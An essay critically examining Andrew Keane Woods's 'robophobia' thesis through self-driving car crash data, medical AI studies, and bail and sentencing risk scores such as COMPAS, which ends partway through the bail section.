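# Andrew Keane Woods's examples of robophobia: self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, bail and sentencing, and autonomous weapons

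## Woods's argument and the example of self-driving cars

Robophobia is a bias against "robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders". The American law professor Andrew Keane Woods defined the word this way in *Robophobia*, a 2022 article in the University of Colorado Law Review. He argues that people routinely choose a human decision-maker over a better machine and write this preference into their rules, and that people lose their lives and liberty as a result. Four of his examples have especially high stakes: self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, risk scores in bail and sentencing, and autonomous weapons.

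Woods's basic argument is that policymakers should judge a machine against the human it would replace, never against perfection. He also distinguishes private from public choices. He would let a patient choose a warm but less accurate doctor because she bears most of the risk herself, whereas a state that bars safer cars from the road puts everybody else at risk.

Woods accepts three reasons to be wary of machines. A machine that does better on average may do worse for a group that has already been treated unfairly, and lawmakers might reasonably reject it for that reason. The companies that sell machines may gain too much power over the people who come to depend on them. And people sometimes trust an output too much because it came from a machine, which psychologists call automation bias.

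Experiments have found both distrust of algorithms and excessive trust in them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had volunteers bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Volunteers who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found instead that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results may differ because Logg's volunteers had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

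So nobody can assume that the bias is present, and the same three questions apply to each of the four examples. Does the machine do better than the human it would replace? Does a law, policy or practice treat the machine worse? Is there a good reason for that treatment?

### The crash in Tempe

About 40,000 people die on American roads every year, and hardly any of those deaths makes national news. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and her death made headlines around the world. Eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests. Woods points out that the governor changed no policy in response to the 1,010 deaths on Arizona roads that year that involved human drivers. He adds that, according to the police, no driver, "man or machine", could have avoided the crash.

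The investigation contradicted that last claim. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said "it would have been difficult to avoid this collision", as Fortune (2018) reported. Two days later the press was reporting a stronger police view, that the crash was "likely unavoidable", though Fortune (2018) noted that the newly released video seemed to conflict with the chief's account. By June the police were calling the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Claims Journal (2018). The car's safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a talent show on her phone. The police concluded that the crash wouldn't have happened without that distraction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

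The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, published the final federal report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. NTSB staff calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. All of this was public well before Woods's article appeared.

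His account of the governor also leaves things out. Uber had already stopped testing in every city when Ducey acted, Fortune (2018) reported, and earlier that month Ducey had opened Arizona's roads to cars with nobody at the wheel. His suspension applied only to Uber. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven 92 million miles in Phoenix without a human driver. If anything, the NTSB thought Arizona was too relaxed, because the state had no process for vetting test plans before the crash and still had none when the investigation closed.

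The suspension does not seem robophobic, because a governor applying Woods's own comparative test had no grounds for thinking this car was safer than a human driver. American drivers cover roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about one death for every 80 million miles. Uber's fleet had one death after a few million miles, though a single death can't establish a rate. States also suspend, without controversy, the licenses of people who kill someone while watching television.

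### A human supervising a machine

The crash is better evidence for another of Woods's claims, that a machine supervised by a person can do worse than either alone. The usual remedy for nervousness about machines is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, supervise or be able to override what the machine does. But people stop paying attention when a machine does the work, and Woods (2020), in *Our Robophobia*, ranked the options for many situations as "Robot only > human only > human + robot".

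The car's logs show how that happened in Tempe. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

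By design, the system then did nothing for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking that would soften a crash but not prevent it. The safety driver had been looking down toward her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

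The system was designed to rely on the woman in the driver's seat, who was relying on it in turn. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when people monitor a system that usually works. Uber had made this more likely by cutting the crew from two to one and rarely checking the cabin camera footage.

Still, the crash supports only half of Woods's ranking. An attentive human driving alone would probably have avoided it, but the Uber software alone would have hit Herzberg anyway.

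A third arrangement was also possible, with a human driving and automatic emergency braking as the backup. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving because it and Uber's system might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 without any help from the driver, and in the other three it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph. This arrangement also combines a human and a machine, but which one backs up the other seems to matter a great deal, and Woods's formula doesn't account for that.

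### What the crash figures show

As evidence that machines drive better, Woods cites Tesla's crash figures. The company reported in 2018 that its cars had one "accident or crash-like event" per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. The national figure was one crash per 492,000 miles. Dividing the first by the second gives 6.8, which Woods rounds to seven times fewer crashes. The Tesla figure is awkward evidence for his claim because Autopilot needs a human to supervise it, and Woods elsewhere ranks that combination of human and machine last.

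Woods admits in a footnote that the fairest comparison would be with a new car of similar value, and regrets having no such numbers. The Tesla report he cites includes a close substitute, the crash rate for Teslas with Autopilot off, which was one per 1.92 million miles. The factor of 6.8 between Teslas with Autopilot on and the average American car therefore combines two differences. Teslas without Autopilot already did better than the average car by a factor of 3.9, which reflects newer vehicles, other safety features and different owners. Teslas with Autopilot did better than those without it by a factor of only 1.7.

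Differences in road type could account for that remainder. People mostly use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person driving by hand crashes once per 3 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, and splits their miles evenly between the two. They would average one crash per 1.5 million miles. If Autopilot had no effect on safety but was used only on highways, it would have one crash per 3 million miles and look twice as safe as driving by hand.

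The two figures also count crashes differently. Tesla has explained that it counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national figure includes police-reported crashes with only minor damage. This makes Tesla look safer by comparison. But the national figure also counts a two-car collision once, although two cars crashed, which makes ordinary cars look safer. Waymo puts the average at 1.8 vehicles per crash, so an ordinary car is in a police-reported crash about every 275,000 miles. Correcting for these two differences would shift the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from Woods's two numbers whether Autopilot helps, or how much.

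Waymo's own record is far stronger evidence, and it covers cars with no human driver. Through June 2026, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares them with human drivers in the same places, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
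|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |

The first row's 55 avoided crashes and 95 percent reduction imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small count, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to average nine such crashes over that distance, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of seeing three or fewer, and nine would still be 84 percent below the human figure.

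Waymo compiles these figures itself, but from crash reports that federal rules require it to file and that anyone can download. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute thinks the fleet now drives enough for direct comparisons of crash rates. Waymo (2026) published her comment with an earlier update. The figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

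The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Woods lacked a comparison for Tesla that accounted for the age of the cars, but one exists for Waymo. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars made little difference.

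Strictly applied, the comparative test compares a machine with the human it replaces, which for a robotaxi is a taxi driver, who is presumably sober. Waymo knows of no public data good enough for that comparison. But even if taxi drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average motorist, they would have had about 29 over the distance in which Waymo had 3.

At the national average, 271 million miles of driving would involve three or four deaths, too few to distinguish a safer car from chance. Waymo accepts this and publishes no separate death rate. Its serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, so frequent deaths would show up there, although the count leaves out crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started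 the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the manufacturer's own simulation.

### Admitting cars that are still worse than people

Woods goes further than the comparative test. He thinks there is a case for allowing cars "only 80 percent as good as human drivers" if wide use would quickly make them much better. People drive about as well as they did twenty years ago, while software improves.

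Adopting self-driving cars while they are still more dangerous than human drivers could save lives overall, but this depends heavily on whether and when the cars improve. If automated cars did all American driving and were 20 percent deadlier than people for two years, they would cause 8,000 extra deaths a year, or 16,000 in total. If they then became 50 percent safer than people, they would save 20,000 lives a year and offset the extra deaths in about ten months. If they took five years to improve instead, there would be 40,000 extra deaths, which would take two years to offset. If they never improved, the extra deaths would never be offset. Woods concedes that the time period matters but offers no way of knowing it beforehand.

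A bigger weakness is the phrase "with broad deployment". The early deaths bring a benefit only if the cars need broad deployment to become safe. If engineers could reach the same safety with a small fleet, test tracks and simulation, the 16,000 deaths would achieve nothing. Waymo's experience suggests they could, since its total driverless mileage is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in one year.

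Many of the dead would also be pedestrians and people in other cars who never consented to take part. Woods himself insists that choices on public roads are public choices, and his first reason for wariness is that the harm may fall on people who have already suffered more than their share of it. A defender could answer that society lets teenagers drive, even though they drive badly, because they will improve. But society lets them learn a few at a time, with an adult in the passenger seat.

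Woods's argument is stronger for cars that are already somewhat safer than human drivers. In his 2020 essay he cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that releasing cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 percent safer, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives. A fleet 10 percent safer that did all the driving would save 4,000 lives a year, so reaching that total would take decades, or cars that kept improving after their release. RAND still seems right that releasing the cars earlier would save lives. Its estimate is a reason not to wait for near-perfect cars, but it doesn't support releasing cars that are less safe than human drivers.

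Woods doubted that the public would accept even a car 75 percent safer. Waymo's growth suggests that he was too pessimistic, but he has a new complaint. He told Krieger, in *Who Decides What AI Decides*, a profile for his law school, that after one of the company's cars ran over a cat in San Francisco, there was "a serious effort to shut it down". The cat, KitKat, lived in a corner shop and died in October 2025. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution urging California to let the voters of each county decide whether driverless cars may operate there. The resolution could have led to a local ban, but it was not itself an attempt to shut Waymo down.

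### Blame and liability

Woods also argues that people punish machines more harshly than they punish other people. He cites a survey, which Jeffrey Rachlinski presented as a conference poster in 2018, in which judges held a self-driving car more responsible than a human-driven one for the same conduct and awarded its victims more money. Later he mentions a study by Edmond Awad and colleagues that found people blaming the human more, but he omits the condition in its title, that drivers get more of the blame "when both make mistakes". The two findings may not conflict, because the judges compared a machine with a person, while Awad's subjects divided the blame between a person and a machine sharing one car.

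Tempe was a case of the second kind, and the legal outcome followed the same pattern. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A negligence claim over a car crash usually depends on whether the driver took reasonable care. If the car has no driver, the injured person must show either that the company was careless or, under product liability law, that the car was defective. In many American states, proving a defective design means showing that a safer design was feasible, so the car is compared with a safer car rather than with a human driver. A car that crashes a tenth as often as people do can still count as defective if a modest change to its software would have prevented the crash in question.

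That is stricter than Woods's comparative test, for a decent reason. The alternatives to Uber's software in 2018 included both a human driver and the same software with Volvo's automatic emergency braking left on. Uber made that change after Herzberg's death, and would have had less reason to do so if its cars only had to be safer than the average driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is well short of perfection but tougher than matching the average driver, since the average includes careless and drunk drivers. The rule on compensation is stricter. Under a 2018 Act, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim even if nobody was at fault, whereas the victim of a human driver has to prove carelessness.

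The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof that they were careless. How much stricter this is than the rules for human-driven cars depends on the country. Germany, for example, already makes the keeper of an ordinary car pay for most injuries it causes, regardless of who was at fault.

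Stricter liability would be a harmful form of robophobia if it kept safer cars off the road, but by Waymo's figures it wouldn't have to. Even if Waymo had to pay for every injury crash its cars were in, and human drivers for only half of theirs, Waymo would pay for fewer crashes per million miles (0.67, compared with almost 1.9 for human drivers).

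## Medical diagnosis: patients and doctors who prefer human judgment

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover from psychosis or a parolee would reoffend. In one, a clinician weighed the information using training and intuition. In the other, someone put the information through a formula or a statistical table. The formula or table did about as well or better in all but one of the studies, and larger reviews have since had similar results.

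Woods describes Meehl's work as a public health campaign that largely failed, because doctors still trust their intuition over decision aids seventy years later. He thinks patients share the bias. In studies he cites, patients followed a physician's advice more readily than a computer's and thought less of doctors who relied on decision aids. He also describes a 2014 advertisement by a national nurses' union in which a patient loses a leg after a robot nurse called FRANK misdiagnoses him. FRANK then tells him he is pregnant, and a human nurse comes to his rescue.

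Some of Woods's evidence doesn't fit his argument. He cites a 2018 survey in which only 36 percent of people would agree to robot-assisted surgery as an example of robophobia. But a surgeon controls the usual surgical robots, so these people weren't rejecting a nonhuman decision-maker. He also files healthcare under bias in "law and public policy", but his passage on it cites no law or regulation, only attitudes and a campaign.

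### Would patients choose a worse doctor?

Woods writes that patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective than the machine. He cites a series of experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). The first offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Students were told that the doctor and the computer were equally accurate, but 40 percent signed up when a doctor would do the assessment and only about a quarter when a computer would. In another experiment, people would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human than the reverse.

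Longoni and colleagues attribute people's resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", a fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted the machine more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, or when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

In those experiments the machine was no better than the human. Three others tested what happens when it is. Participants compared provider X, who was always human, with provider Y, who was a second human for some participants and a computer for others. They gave their preference on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored Y. These were the average answers when Y was a computer with a better record than the human:

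| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so participants leaned toward the machine whenever it was better, as Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. The original paper reported resistance because participants leaned even more strongly toward a human who was better by the same amount.

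In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and called that reading "obviously wrong". They explained that patients see it as a drawback if a provider is a machine, but weigh that against accuracy and price. In a further experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in all three respects. Whether the provider was a human or a machine counted slightly more than accuracy and much more than price. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and people would presumably care more about a wider gap.

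So Woods has the result backwards. His mistake is understandable, because the researchers themselves wrote in Harvard Business Review's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?* that patients are reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors". Other scholars had made the same error, as Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) complained in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, part of an exchange published two years before Woods's article.

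People do seem to have a milder aversion. *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (Bartsch, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had helped to produce it, even alongside a doctor. This is hard to reconcile with Longoni's finding that the resistance disappears when a doctor is in charge. The aversion may partly reflect beliefs about accuracy, though. Pezzo and Beckstead cite a suggestion that people who are told nothing about a computer's accuracy assume it is worse than a doctor. People who prefer a doctor for this reason may be misinformed, but they aren't knowingly choosing worse care.

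The aversion also hasn't stopped people from using AI for medical questions. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. This is weak evidence that they would accept a machine in place of a doctor, since a chatbot is free, is available at any hour and often replaces a web search. The chatbots may not help them much. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when working alone, but people using the same chatbots did so in only about a third, no better than people without them. The chatbots were 2024 models, but much of the trouble arose because people left out symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from several.

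### The knee X-rays

Woods also argues that machines can make medicine fairer. He writes that algorithms analyzing the X-rays of underserved patients found diseases that doctors had missed "due to implicit bias". He makes this point three times, once attributing it to "studies", but all three footnotes cite the same 2021 paper by Emma Pierson and colleagues.

Pierson's team wanted to know why Black patients with arthritic knees report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the usual measure of damage might miss something inside it. That measure is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957 and was based on coal miners in Lancashire, England, according to slides published by the National Academies. The team trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict how much pain patients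 reported, then tested it on the X-rays of 1,295 other patients. The network's predictions accounted for 43 percent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 percent for radiologists' grades.

This suggests that much of the unexplained pain does come from the knee. But the study didn't test whether the radiologists were biased. They were applying a standard scale, and nobody had asked them to predict pain, so an unprejudiced radiologist could have given the same grades. The network predicted pain; it didn't discover a disease that the radiologists had missed, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-rays it was using. Medical Xpress (2021), like Woods, reported the results as proof of bias in diagnosis.

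The study still gives Woods a different but good argument, that a flawed human standard can do harm for decades and an algorithm can expose it. If surgeons replaced the old grade with the network's measure, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would double, from 11 to 22 percent. However, a network trained without any Black patients explained only about half as much of the racial gap as networks trained on equally large but diverse data. This illustrates Woods's own first reason for wariness, that a machine may serve some groups worse than others.

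### Doctors, AI and the two together

The most useful recent evidence directly comparing doctors, AI and doctors with AI comes from *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026). They gave 101 American generalist physicians written cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, and the researchers used those ratings to penalize both harmful recommendations and important omissions.

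The physicians did better with AI than without it, but leading AI models did better working alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's.

In Woods's notation, the result was robot only > human + robot > human only. He ranks human + robot last, but here it came second. Unlike Uber's safety driver, these physicians did the work themselves and had the machine as a backup.

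The study has limits as a test of replacing doctors. The cases were mostly not urgent, and they arrived as text, so a human had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. The scoring also rewards completeness, and a physician may leave out routine advice that a chatbot would spell out. The AI systems varied widely, and their recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, mostly through omissions. Wu and colleagues also ask, as Woods would, "compared with what?" Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, which matters to patients who wait months for a specialist.

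There is also good evidence from real patients that AI can help doctors. In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which an AI marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to a single radiologist. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to results published in 2025.

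Woods attributes doctors' rejection of good advice from machines to overconfidence and distrust. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, offers an explanation that doesn't require bias. Suppose some workers are better than an algorithm and others are worse, and an employer can't tell which is which. If only the better workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove that a worker was good. The worse workers would then have a reason to override it too, even when they expected the algorithm to be right. In equilibrium they sometimes do, which reduces accuracy. The model isn't specifically about medicine, but it fits Woods's evidence that patients think less of doctors who use decision aids. If it is right, teaching doctors to trust machines won't help much while patients and employers still reward them for overruling the machines.

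### Malpractice and licensing

Malpractice law might give doctors another reason to ignore AI. An American patient who sues usually has to show that the doctor fell short of what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who follows the advice departs from normal practice and may be liable if the patient is harmed, while a doctor who gives the usual dose is fairly safe even if the patient does worse. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. The same rule would also discourage a doctor from acting on an unusual idea of her own, so it isn't aimed at machines.

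Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the danger is smaller than the doctrine implies. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. These jurors judged doctors more harshly for disregarding a correct machine, which is close to the opposite of robophobia. The legal standard may also shift toward using AI. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that two-thirds of American physicians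 already use language models, and consulting one could become part of what competent doctors normally do.

Licensing rules favor humans more openly, since American states require a license to practice medicine and issue it only to people. Even so, regulators have let machines act alone in a few narrow areas. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

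Other rules reserve decisions for people. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny insurance coverage because a treatment isn't medically necessary. The rule has a decent rationale, since insurers save money by denying claims and could tune software to deny more of them. But requiring a person to sign off doesn't guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated system.

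A 2025 Illinois law is a better example for Woods than anything in his healthcare passage. It prohibits companies from providing therapy through AI and bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Illinois had grounds for concern, since general-purpose chatbots have sometimes responded dangerously to people in crisis. But the ban makes no exception for a system shown to work. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it doesn't show that the chatbot is as good. But for somebody who can't find or afford a therapist, the waiting list is the realistic alternative, and by the comparative test the ban may leave that person worse off.

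### Choosing for a child

Woods treats a patient's choice of a human doctor as mostly private, but his own example shows how easily it can affect someone else. He imagines a man called Alfred, who likes the warmth of human doctors and chooses them despite knowing that they have lower success rates than machines. Alfred also takes his child to a human doctor, so the child bears a risk for the sake of Alfred's reassurance.

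American law gives parents wide discretion over medical care, and courts generally step in only when a parent's refusal of treatment puts a child in serious danger. Choosing a competent pediatrician over a machine doesn't come close to that today. That could change if machines became so much better that avoiding them meant missing treatable cancers, but their advantage would have to be much larger and better proven than it is now. Parents may also be less stubborn than Alfred. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when people considered care for someone else, although parents may see their own child as a special case.

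Often the doctor makes the choice for the patient. When a doctor leaves an AI's good suggestion out of a treatment plan, the patient may never hear of it. By Woods's distinction this is a public choice, and the physicians in Wu's study made it often.

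## Bail and sentencing: risk scores and the judges who use them

In criminal courts, people harmed by a bad prediction rarely choose who makes it. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or other court official decides whether the defendant may go home until trial. The official can release the defendant on a promise to return, demand cash bail that the defendant loses by not appearing, or in some cases keep the defendant in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. A risk assessment tool makes the same prediction statistically, usually from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge. Some courts also use risk scores in sentencing.

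Woods thinks that risk scores could keep more people out of jail and reduce racial bias, and that the public, the press and the courts have judged them too harshly. His main evidence is a California referendum, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica and a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision.

### Proposition 25

In 2018 California passed a law, SB 10, to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessment. The bail industry forced a referendum on it, Proposition 25, and about 56 percent of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Woods quotes two opponents who attacked the law's use of algorithms. One of them, Jeff Clayton, ran the bail industry's lobbying group. Woods notes that the industry fought the measure but doesn't mention Clayton's role.

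Under the law, judges would have used the scores as advice and made the final decision themselves, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have been released automatically, while those accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail. For most crimes in between, a tool would have rated the defendant's risk, according to LAist's *Prop 25 Fails*. Low-risk defendants would have gone home, and high-risk defendants would have stayed in jail until they could argue for release before a judge.

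The system that voters kept is also partly mechanical. Each California county has a schedule that sets bail by offense, and defendants who can pay the listed amount can often leave without seeing a judge. Voters were choosing between a formula that required payment based on the charge and one that used estimated risk and required no payment.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, Human Rights Watch and the state NAACP campaigned against Prop 25, as did bail bond companies and law enforcement groups, according to Mother Jones' *California Votes to Keep Cash Bail*. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* reported that the state Republican Party objected to the cost.

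Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) condemned cash bail too. It argued that the scores would reproduce racial bias in policing, and that whoever controlled a tool could lower its threshold to lock up more people. It also objected that the law gave judges "nearly unlimited discretion to incarcerate", and called for mandatory release for most minor charges, which would have left less to human judgment. Human Rights Watch therefore distrusted judges as well as algorithms.

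Some of the campaign did appeal to fear of machines. The California Secretary of State's official voter guide carried an argument against "computer-generated predictive modeling based on mathematical algorithms". The argument's sponsors presumably thought this would win votes, but the result doesn't show how many it won. Parts of California already used the tools, and the measure would have made them mandatory, as EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) pointed out. The vote didn't get rid of them. Illinois has since abolished cash bail without requiring scores, so it wasn't unreasonable to dislike both cash bail and mandatory scores.

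### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. These percentages are called false positive rates. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores meant the same for both races, because Black and white defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates.

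Both sides could be right. Suppose a risk score means the same thing in two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60 percent of those marked high risk reoffend, and 20 percent of the rest do. The tool marks 50 people as high risk in group A and 25 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk, reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Marked high risk, don't reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Not marked, reoffend | 10 | 15 |
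| Not marked, don't reoffend | 40 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be marked high-risk as such a person in group B. The court could reduce group A's rate of these mistaken marks to 14 percent by removing the mark at random from about 29 of the group's 50 marked people. But about 17 of those 29 would reoffend. The score would also no longer mean the same thing in both groups, because 34 percent of the people without a mark would reoffend in group A, compared with 20 percent in group B.

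Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this conflict is general. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, risk scores can't meet three conditions at once: a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group, future offenders have the same average score in each group, and so do future non-offenders. Woods cites the proof but misstates it. He lists three definitions of fairness as mutually exclusive, but the first two are equivalent as he words them, because a score that marks 30 percent of each group must also leave 70 percent of each unmarked.

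The conflict makes Woods's comparative test harder to apply, because one decision-maker can be better by one standard of fairness and worse by another. He answers that an algorithm forces people to choose a goal openly, whereas a judge makes the same choice case by case without stating it. He is partly right, since the same mathematical conflict applies to judges and algorithms. But the records show arrests and charges, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a court that openly chooses to predict crime may still lack the data to do it.

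ProPublica didn't compare COMPAS with judges, and Woods is right that this leaves open the most important question, which is whether judges do any better. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data and asked them to predict who would reoffend. As a group, the volunteers were about as accurate as COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, they wrongly flagged 37 percent of Black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants, while COMPAS wrongly flagged 40 percent and 25 percent of the same two groups. The volunteers weren't judges, but the experiment suggests that much of the disparity would remain if people made the predictions. Still, it was reasonable for ProPublica to investigate COMPAS without first testing judges, because COMPAS was a secret commercial formula that officials used on people facing jail.

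### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't examine how the company calculated the scores. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consult a score but not to treat it as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. It also required the scores to come with written warnings, including one that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

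Woods takes the ruling as a sign of skepticism about machines. But COMPAS only estimates the chance of another offense, while a sentence also depends on how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame. Even a perfect prediction shouldn't settle the sentence by itself. Judges can't hand the decision to a psychologist or a probation officer either.

The warnings fit Woods's argument better, because no court tells judges to warn defendants that nobody has validated the judges' own sense of who is dangerous. Even so, the court let the state use a secret formula against a defendant who couldn't inspect it, which is hard to describe as hostility to machines.

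### Could a machine make better bail decisions?

The best evidence that it could comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and four colleagues. They used records of about 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on part of the data to predict who would miss court, then tested it on other cases. Missing court was the only risk state law told judges to consider. The model used the charge, the criminal record and age, but not race.

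The team estimated that following the model could cut missed court appearances by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent without more missed appearances. It could do this while also jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court.

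The model is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical records, but one tells the judge that he plans to leave the state, so the judge jails him. The model would rate him as safe to release as the other man, and would look better than it is.

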